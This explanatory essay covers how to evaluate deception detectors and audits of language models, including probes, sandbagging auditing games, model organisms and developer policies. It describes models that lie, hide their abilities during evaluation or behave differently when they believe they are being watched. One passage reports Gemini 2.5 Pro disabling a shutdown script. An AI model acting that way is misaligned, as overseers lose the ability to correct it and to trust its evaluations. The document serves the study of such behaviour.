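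Tests of lie detectors often have the same fault, because the lies come from a model told to lie and the honest replies come from ordinary conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. Three language models answered factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easy version of the test, each answer stayed with the prompt that produced it. In the harder version, both answers followed the character's prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt.

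These are the AUROCs of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over 15 characters (0.5 is chance):

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 |
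| Honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The same kind of statements, plus questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two probes did worse than guessing once the prompts matched. Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row, with training data designed to separate truth from obedience, because they had found that most earlier probes confused the two. On a test where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it, almost every earlier probe scored below chance. Their probe scored perfectly, which they say is unsurprising given its training, so its result on the characters is more interesting.

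The right-hand column is not a reliable measure of these probes' accuracy on real deception, for two reasons. First, von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the normal assistant's beliefs as a lie, even in role-play, and Smith and colleagues would dispute that label. Second, the researchers inserted the true answers after the character's prompt, where the model would not have given them. The comparison is still good evidence that the left-hand column overstates what the probes had learned.

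Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop when they changed the affected cases instead of the controls. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance. A probe designed by Apollo Research scored a median of 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.52 on organisms trained to lie. The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

These drops seem to have different causes. The researchers took one of the trained behaviours, a secret belief about the user's gender, and produced it with a prompt instead. The Apollo probe still scored at chance, while the other probe scored 0.85. Apparently, the Apollo probe can't detect this kind of lie at all, whereas training made the lie harder for the other probe to detect.

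For medical tests, *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance* describes the ideal study as one that gives a single group of consecutive patients both the test and the reference standard, which is the best available way of finding the true diagnosis. To match this, an auditor would have to audit every model a developer trains, in order, and also establish whether each one deceives people. Nobody can do that yet, so auditors have to collect bad and clean models separately and can only try to make both groups varied and realistic.

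### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A probe produces a score, and whoever runs the audit should decide how high a score counts as a flag. They should fix this threshold, like the pass mark, before they see the results. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that 16 of 18 studies had chosen their thresholds afterwards. According to the review, this makes the findings less likely to replicate in other studies.

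A threshold can be wrong even when researchers intend to set it on separate data. The developers of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. They described averaging the probe's scores over each reply, then choosing a threshold that 1% of ordinary chat replies would exceed. But their released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the replies, and Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by doing the same. When they calculated the threshold as described, the same probe's detection rate on the same role-play data fell to 73.2%.

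The results on trained organisms also suggest that the threshold was in the wrong place. The Apollo probe's median AUROC on them was 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, almost at chance. If its specificity was the intended 99%, its sensitivity was about 5%. A clean result would then multiply the odds that a model is lying by 0.95 ÷ 0.99 = 0.96, which is hardly any evidence.

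An auditor who adjusts the threshold to suit the organisms would need other organisms to test it. The tuning data also has to resemble the replies in the audit, because a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat could flag far more than 1% of honest replies to an auditor's pointed questions.

A high AUROC can hide this difficulty because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of falsified runs when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. An auditor should therefore ask for sensitivity at the false-alarm rate they can accept.

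### Checking only the flagged models

Developers investigate flagged models more closely than cleared ones, and the interventions in the previous section can confirm only positive findings. This leads to partial verification, one of the five kinds of bias that Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. The numbers below are invented.

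Suppose 20 of 200 models have a problem. An audit flags 10 of these and 20 of the clean ones, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 160 ÷ 180, or 89%. The developers then thoroughly investigate all 30 flagged models, but only 17 of the 170 cleared ones, chosen at random. Among those 17 they find one affected model, which is the expected number. If they use only the models they investigated, they will calculate a sensitivity of 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, instead of 50%, and a specificity of 16 ÷ 36, or 44%, instead of 89%.

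Because they chose the 17 at random, they can correct the error by counting each one ten times. If they had investigated none of the cleared models, they would have found no misses and could not have calculated the true sensitivity.

Other kinds of bias on the list come from the reference standard. Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated helps decide who has the disease. The sepsis review found a version of this in 10 of its 18 studies, where the reference standard for both tests included the rival test. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their work. Their best detector on trained organisms was a language model that reads the organism's written reasoning, and it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They had already discarded cases where that reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the detector would probably do worse on a model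 that lied without writing down its reasons.

The reference standard can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one public data set of lies, in which models answer hazardous science questions under pressure. The checker disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Some of the disagreements may be the checker's mistakes. But if 34% of the "lies" were correct answers, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a sensitivity of about 66%.

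Begg and McNeil (1988) describe another source of error in radiology, where researchers sometimes leave out scans that nobody could interpret. Cooney and colleagues similarly left out one organism because it did not lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but in an audit, a probe that can't be trained on the target gives no warning. An estimate of the audit's sensitivity should therefore count such cases as misses.

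### The sandbagging game

Most of these difficulties came up in a blind test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in December 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. A red team supplied five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. The teams played a trial game with simple models, then a final game with harder ones.

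In the first phase of the final game, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, it investigated the same five models and could also train them. The blue team did not learn its first-phase results in between.

| | Sandbaggers caught | Benign models cleared | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 40 person-hours |
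| Final game, phase one | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 160 person-hours |
| Final game, phase two | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 80 person-hours |

In phase one, the blue team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. The only one of the five models it judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger. It caught the other sandbagger partly by luck, since it was 75% confident that the model was sandbagging on the task where it really was, but 92% confident about a different task, where it wasn't. In phase two, the team caught the sandbagger it had missed but became less confident that the one it had caught was sandbagging, so its sensitivity stayed at one half.

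These results are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99% for a sensitivity of 1 in 2, and from 0% to 71% for a specificity of 0 in 3. The audit cleared all three benign models in the trial and none in phase one, but a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten if specificity had not changed. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are not enough to estimate detection rates.

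The game is more informative about why the mistakes happened. Medical reviewers look for sources of error with QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies of test accuracy that covers how researchers selected the patients, carried out the test, established the true diagnosis, and followed the patients through the study. In *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, only 120 of 308 studies of tests for blood clots had a low risk of bias in all four areas.

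The **selection** of models made the game deliberately hard. The red team could give benign models harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning or overusing double negatives. The trial models had no such quirks, and the blue team raised no false alarms on them. The contrast is like trying a diagnostic test on healthy controls and then on patients with confusing symptoms. Real models have quirks too, but the red team picked these to mislead, so specificity may be higher in an ordinary audit than in the final game.

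The blue team ran the test without knowing which models were which, and the rules set in advance how confident it had to be to win. Medical studies are often less careful. Only 2 of the 18 sepsis studies reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. But the rules rewarded the blue team for reporting more than 90% confidence that a sandbagger was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its figures as a result.

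The blue team's expectations also affected its judgement. One benign model was a copy of a small reference model that the blue team knew to be safe, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected it to outperform the reference model, found its failures suspicious, and put the chance of sandbagging at 95%.

The reference standard was unusually good. A model counted as a sandbagger only if a password raised its score on some evaluation by at least 10 percentage points, and benign models could not score more than 5 points below the models they came from. The password criterion proves that a sandbagger could do better, but not that it knew it was hiding anything, so the game is a better test of methods for detecting underperformance than of methods for detecting intent.

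The audit was weakest in its follow-through. The most successful method in phase two was to train a model on one correct example and see how much its score rose. The blue team ran out of time to try this on one of the benign models, or on the task where the second sandbagger was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have corrected both verdicts, but their analysis was not blind, so these can't be counted as two more successes. Training also raised the scores of some benign models by 10 points or more, and the blue team would probably still have had some false alarms.

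### How the deception probes did in the game

The probes were arguably the best method in phase one, although the blue team hardly used them. For the sandbagger that the blue team missed, the probes gave clearly raised scores on many tasks, a more consistent pattern than in any other model. Later checks showed that the scores were higher when the model was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked its abilities. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the scores.

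The blue team had reasons for doubt. Double negatives set off the probes in a benign model as well as in the other sandbagger, and the team found no clean way to correct for this. One of the probes for that sandbagger also failed a validation check, because its deception scores did not rise when the team told the model to sandbag. The team rightly set that probe aside.

The probes also raised suspicion of a second benign model because of a poor baseline. The blue team had used a small set of ordinary conversations to decide what score was normal. The suspicious result disappeared with a larger and more varied set. As with the Apollo probe's threshold, a calibration choice changed the verdict without any change to the probe.

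The probes flagged one of two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged two of three benign models, one of which a better baseline would have cleared. The sample is too small to tell whether this result is promising or poor. It does show that an auditor can't use even a correct signal without knowing its false-alarm rate. If the blue team had seen the same pattern of scores in 50 sandbaggers and almost no benign models, it would have had good reason to believe the probes.

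### Which benchmarks include clean models

A benchmark can measure specificity only if it includes models with nothing to find. Several well-known ones don't:

| Benchmark | Models with a problem | Clean models | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective | 1 | 0 | Whether teams find that objective |
| AuditBench | 56 | 0 | Sensitivity to planted behaviours |
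| Cooney and colleagues | 13 | 0, but with control questions | Specificity for answers, not for models |
| Egler and colleagues | 8 | 5 | Both, very roughly |
| Taylor and colleagues, both games | 4 | 6 | Both, very roughly |

Larger sets are possible. According to Taylor and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues earlier fine-tuned 648 models to be either benign or malicious. The set of five Qwen3-8B organisms described earlier is small, but its matched controls are well-chosen clean models.

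A benchmark without clean models can reward an auditor that reports faults in every model. AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent could score quite well by using its ten guesses to name the ten most common faults for every model. That agent would be useless to a developer whose model had none of those faults.

Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B, the model used to make AuditBench's main organisms, about four of the planted behaviours. It confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to show any of them. Two newer Qwen models confessed in at most 2.5%. In a separate set of 22 yes-or-no questions, the original Llama model also claimed to have a hidden objective. An auditor who relied on confessions could easily flag this clean model by mistake, and AuditBench's success rate would not reflect the error.

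Testers also have to check that the models they label clean really are clean. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their agent's false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless training had introduced by accident. If so, the agent was partly right to flag those models, because they were mislabelled. One remedy is to define "clean" narrowly, as free of one specified behaviour. A flag for some other real fault would still count as a false alarm about that behaviour, but the tester could report it separately.

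For the deception probe, the auditor could pair each organism that lies about its work with a control that has the same training topics, quirks and writing style but reports honestly. Someone else should hold the answer key until the auditor has recorded a verdict on every model. STARD, a checklist for reporting such studies, covers much of what the auditor should publish. *Reference Values for the Six-Minute Walk Test in Healthy Children and Adolescents* lists items including blinding, missing data, confidence intervals, the counts of true and false results, and whether everyone received the reference test. If the probe made no mistakes on ten such pairs, its miss rate and false-alarm rate could each still be as high as 26%.

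## Deciding how far a safety audit may rely on the method

An auditor who knows a method's error rates, even roughly, still has to decide what to use it for. A method can be good enough to help reviewers decide where to look but far too weak to justify clearing a model for release. Separating four levels of reliance helps because each needs different evidence.

| Level of reliance | Required evidence | Helpful evidence | Irrelevant evidence | Harm from a wrong call |
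|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method suggests leads, and behavioural tests check them | A way to check each lead, and more true leads per hour than a random search | A pass on a relevant testbed | Proof that the method misses nothing | Reviewers waste time, or stop looking where the method reports nothing |
| 2. The method supports a conclusion that the auditor reached by other means | Confirmation on the target by a controlled intervention, or a known false-alarm rate on similar cases; also a reason to think the method doesn't share the other evidence's mistakes | Passes on several recipes | Whether the method would find other faults | The auditor counts the same evidence twice and becomes too sure |
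| 3. A clean result counts in favour of release | Miss and false-alarm rates for each recipe, with the same threshold and access as in the audit | Reasons to think the target resembles the organisms on which the method did well | Confirmed positive findings | The company releases a faulty model, perhaps after cutting other tests |
| 4. The decision rests on the method alone | Very low miss rates for every fault that would block release, including in models trained to evade the method | A nearly complete account of what the target computes | Successes in audits that also used other tools | A single blind spot lets a dangerous model through |

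At levels 1 and 2, the auditor can check the method's findings on the target itself, but levels 3 and 4 depend on the method's miss rate.

### One audit at all four levels

Take the company that wants to release a model that writes software and reports on its own work. Its auditor has the deception probe and knows three things about it (all the figures in this example are invented):

- The probe passed on organisms that one recipe had taught to lie about their work. It flagged 9 of 10 liars and 1 of 10 honest controls.
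- On three other recipes, with ten pairs each, it flagged 8, 5 and 2 of the liars, and 1 of 10 controls each time.
- On the target model, it gave high scores to many reports about failed tests. When the auditor suppressed the probe's direction on new tasks of this kind, the share of false reports fell from 30% to 14%. Random directions of the same size left it between 28% and 31%.

The auditor can use the probe to find leads. The auditor has time to compare 400 reports with the logs, so they take the 300 with the highest probe scores and another 100 at random. Of the 300, 36 are false (12%), compared with 1 of the 100. The rate among all reports could still be as high as about 5%, but the probe clearly finds false reports at a higher rate than a random search. This comparison uses the target's own reports and a label anyone can check, so the auditor could rely on it even if the probe had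 never passed a testbed.

The random checks matter because a reviewer who read only flagged reports would never learn which false reports the probe misses. The auditor should also try a cheaper tool, such as a language model that reads the reports. If that tool finds as many false reports as the probe does, the probe is worth keeping only if it finds some that the tool misses.

Next, the auditor asks whether the model knew that the 36 reports were false. From the model's written reasoning and its behaviour under clearer instructions, the auditor estimates an 80% probability that it did, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the probe gives high scores three times as often to knowing falsehoods as to honest mistakes, though this ratio is hard to measure because testers lack trustworthy labels for the two. The odds then rise to 12 to 1, or 92%, but only if the probe and the other evidence err for different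 reasons. If both respond to the same evasive wording, the probability should stay at 80%.

The intervention helps here because wording alone can't explain why false reports became rarer when the auditor suppressed this direction but not when the auditor suppressed others. That result doesn't prove that the direction represents an intention to deceive, so the auditor can cite the probe in support of the conclusion only if the other evidence is enough without it. If the auditor is wrong, the company may train the model not to deceive when the real fault was a confusing instruction, and the false reports will continue.

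The company then retrains the model, and the probe flags nothing in the new version. If the company used the probe's scores in that training, the model might have learned to keep them low, and the auditor should ignore the result. Suppose the company didn't use them. Before seeing this result, the auditor put the chance that the new model knowingly misreports its work at 5%, and the company wants it below 1%.

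| Recipe that the target most resembles | Liars missed | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | 1 of 10 | 0.6% |
| The one with 5 of 10 flagged | 5 of 10 | 2.8% |
| The worst one | 8 of 10 | 4.5% |

Only the best recipe brings the risk below 1%, and its miss rate was estimated from ten organisms. The true miss rate on that recipe could be as high as 39%, which would leave a risk of about 2.3%. The target's habits also came from ordinary training, unlike those of any organism, so the auditor has no good reason to assume the best case. The successful intervention doesn't lower the risk, because it confirmed something the probe had found, and the risk comes from what the probe may have missed.

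So the clean result should hardly count in favour of release. The auditor can report it with the worst recipe's miss rate, but should do as much other testing as if the probe had never been run. Clean results would deserve more weight only if the probe's developers found out why it fails on the worst recipe, fixed the problem, and tested the probe on many new organisms.

This probe's results alone are not enough to decide the release. A dangerous model might sabotage code without misreporting anything, and the auditor has never tested whether the probe detects that. Even at detecting lies about work, the probe would do badly. If 50 of 1,000 models were liars of the worst kind, it would clear 40 of them and block 95 of the 950 honest models.

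In 2024 Roger Grosse sketched on Anthropic's research blog how interpretability might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. Developers would look for features "of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if these fired more than a handful of times in use. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill questions how developers would find such features. By definition they almost never fire on harmless outputs, and automated methods for describing a feature need examples of it firing. Grosse had already conceded that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk" (quoted in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*).

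### Amodei's brain scan

Others expect that audits will be able to rely on interpretability much more than on the invented probe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aims to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the faults they found, and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

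Amodei's argument starts from the weakness of behavioural tests. Looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is unreliable. Amodei was also encouraged by recent progress in tracing circuits and by the blue-team game. The teams in that game had other tools too, so it supports reliance at levels 1 and 2 better than at level 3.

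Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% of the concepts at most, so a scan that found no faults would have covered little of the model. Such a scan wouldn't necessarily miss 97% of faults, since a fault might involve many concepts and leave many traces.

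If a method reliably found most problems, a clean result would be useful evidence for releasing a model, but it would not be enough on its own, because the problems the method missed could include the worst ones. Amodei describes the scan as working in tandem with other techniques. He bets strongly that interpretability will reach this point within 5 to 10 years, but worries that very powerful AI could arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

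### Nanda's several layers

Nanda used to accept the argument that developers have to look inside a model because a deceptive one can easily fake its answers but not its activations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects this argument because it holds behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth on real models, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

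Nanda also suspects that models combine some clean, readable structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception is probably in the clean part, but nobody can be sure. An auditor who wants to rule out deception would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and even 99% might not be enough.

One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only the part they understood. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers try to explain. The suggestion would work in principle, but auditors can't use it yet.

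Nanda's claim is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns AI far more capable than people and a very high standard, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda expects earlier systems to be easier to evaluate, and doesn't try to forecast what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence. For example, a probe that uses little compute might run all the time and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detects a possible problem.

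A mediocre method can still be worth adding to an audit. Suppose the other tests miss 30% of dangerous models and a probe misses half. If they miss for unrelated reasons, only 15% of dangerous models get past both. If the probe misses every model that the other tests miss, 30% still get through. Adding a method can also increase false alarms. If two independent tests each flag 10% of safe models, 19% of safe models get at least one flag.

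Nanda and Amodei both want interpretability used alongside other methods, so they would probably agree about levels 1 and 2. They disagree about level 3, and about whether anyone can lower the miss rate enough, soon enough, for an audit to rely heavily on a clean result. Present evidence favors Nanda's view, because the published miss rates are high or very uncertain, and they come from tests on planted faults. The practical danger, as a commenter on Nanda's post pointed out, is that people become too confident that their methods catch everything and then make release decisions on that basis.

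### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda also co-wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. Researchers start with the simplest method that might work and build a more complicated one only if that fails.

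The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. It now thinks it learned little from this measure about whether SAEs were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

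Another of its cases shows that an auditor can learn a lot without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was told that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this wording. Google DeepMind concludes that white-box methods are not inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, and that rigour comes from testing rival explanations with several kinds of evidence.

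In a companion piece, Google DeepMind describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security hole in important code, developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for different responses. Investigators can gather evidence for and against each explanation of the incident without proving anything about the rest of the model. This is level 2 reliance, and the audit of the 36 false reports worked the same way.

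Critics object that the team is settling for too little. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter worries that whole areas of AI safety no longer try to solve the underlying problem, and that important discoveries seldom come from people who must show a practical benefit within ten years. One reply in the programme's defence is that many small improvements can add up to a large reduction in risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat black-box baselines, they will select for whatever raises the score, whether or not it brings understanding.

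For an auditor with a release date, the pragmatic side is more convincing, since levels 1 and 2 don't need complete understanding. The critics have a stronger case about level 4. If any method is ever to support a release decision by itself, someone will probably have to do the ambitious work that the team has stopped doing. (The team accepts that part of the field should continue it.)

### Are model organisms useful settings?

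Google DeepMind recommends some testbeds as proxy tasks, but not as the starting point for open-ended research. It recommends that such research start in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that resembles future systems in important ways and looks useful from several points of view. It leaves out toy models, tiny language models and model organisms, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It does recommend a model organism with a hidden goal as a proxy task, and praises the blue-team game as one. Its reservation about the game is that the teams received training data with some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search for them.

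A critic in *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot, but I’m somewhat skeptical* argues that organisms are often better stand-ins for future models than current models are, because future models will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation, and possibly scheming against their developers. The critic gives the example of prefilling, where a tester writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling may work now only because models aren't looking out for it. A developer could teach an organism to recognise the trick and test whether white-box methods then do better than prefilling. Experiments on current models could instead favour prefilling.

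One of the programme's authors replied that it is fine to build an organism to test a specific, expected property, but doubted that discoveries made by exploring an organism freely would hold elsewhere. The critic largely agreed about free exploration but still thought that work on methods should rely more on organisms. The author preferred to use a real model wherever one shows the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it recognised that it was being tested.

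Both sides agree on most of what an auditor needs. Both accept tests in which the tester writes down one claim and builds model organisms to challenge it. The critic's example suggests that it would also be useful to test the deception probe on a model organism that has been given information about probes and trained to evade them.

### What developers required in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most explicit example of a developer giving interpretability a formal role. The version that took effect on 8 July sets out plans for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. These plans include alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and adversarial tests of the auditing methods. Anthropic also plans to publish notable findings in its Risk Reports and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them.

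Anthropic's policy asks for strong arguments that the risk is low, because the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy doesn't say how good a method must be. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry apply very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because those systems might manipulate the evidence. Interpretability results need the same scrutiny, since language models now describe features and run audits.

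Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is good. Outside review partly answers this objection. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. How much this helps will depend on whether reviewers can examine the methods behind a finding of no problems, including how often those methods miss problems.

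Such plans can also change quickly. Anthropic's public safety roadmap included systematic alignment assessments in a goal with a target date of 1 October 2026. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired that goal and removed it from the roadmap. The removal doesn't show that the assessments stopped, but it leaves outsiders with one fewer commitment to check.

In practice, Anthropic weighs many kinds of evidence together. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and abilities such as keeping secrets. In January 2026 it also reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. This is the right kind of test for level 3, but the result is little help in estimating how often the audits would miss a more careful saboteur.

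### Outside auditors and regulators

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that outside auditors have no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Amodei had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. An auditor who receives only a probe's final scores also needs to talk to the people who built it, because they know which versions failed and when they chose the threshold. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards also fear that embedded auditors would grow too friendly with the staff. They are wary of Anthropic's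 wish to redact sensitive material, although Amodei promised not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Behavioural checks also have a weakness, because a model may act differently depending on its user. Krywko describes tests in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when they believed the person worked for an AI company. Newer models no longer mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. An auditor who uses behavioural tests to check a probe's leads should therefore not drop a lead just because the model behaved well for the auditor.

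*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that regulators, including in California, have built on them. In 2025 Amodei opposed making interpretability tests compulsory because it wasn't clear what a law should require. His alternative was a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. It was still unclear in 2026 what a law should require, because there was no standard for audits. A regulator could ask a company which methods it had used, but would have had no agreed miss rate to judge them against. Disclosure would be more useful if companies also reported how far they relied on each method and what evidence supported that reliance.

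### Proposals for shared guidelines

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proposed in June that the field develop such standards itself. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same network behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Peer review would not have warned a company that relied on either one.

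Under the proposal, researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could add to them at any time. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines. A tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

They also list some first checks for an auditor of interpretability research:

- try the explanation on altered inputs and on data held back from the study;
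- use random or complete samples, and report the cases that failed;
- run the method on null models;
- test causal claims by intervention.

Some methods need further checks. For example, someone who claims that an SAE feature represents a concept should also look for cases where the concept is present but the feature does not fire.

These checks would catch many of the faults that have misled researchers, and they suit levels 1 and 2 well. They aren't enough for level 3, because a method could pass all four general checks without anyone knowing how often it misses a hidden objective. A guideline for release decisions would also need to require error rates.

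Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want any auditing system to be tested and refined in practice before it is adopted. Precedents include minimum reporting rules for gene-activity experiments in biology and a standard way to grade clinical evidence in medicine.

The tracking system could be the most useful part for safety audits. Suppose a company relied on an SAE because its features had good descriptions, and researchers then showed that SAEs trained on random networks could score about as well. With a record of what each claim depended on, the company could find and reopen every release decision that had used those descriptions.
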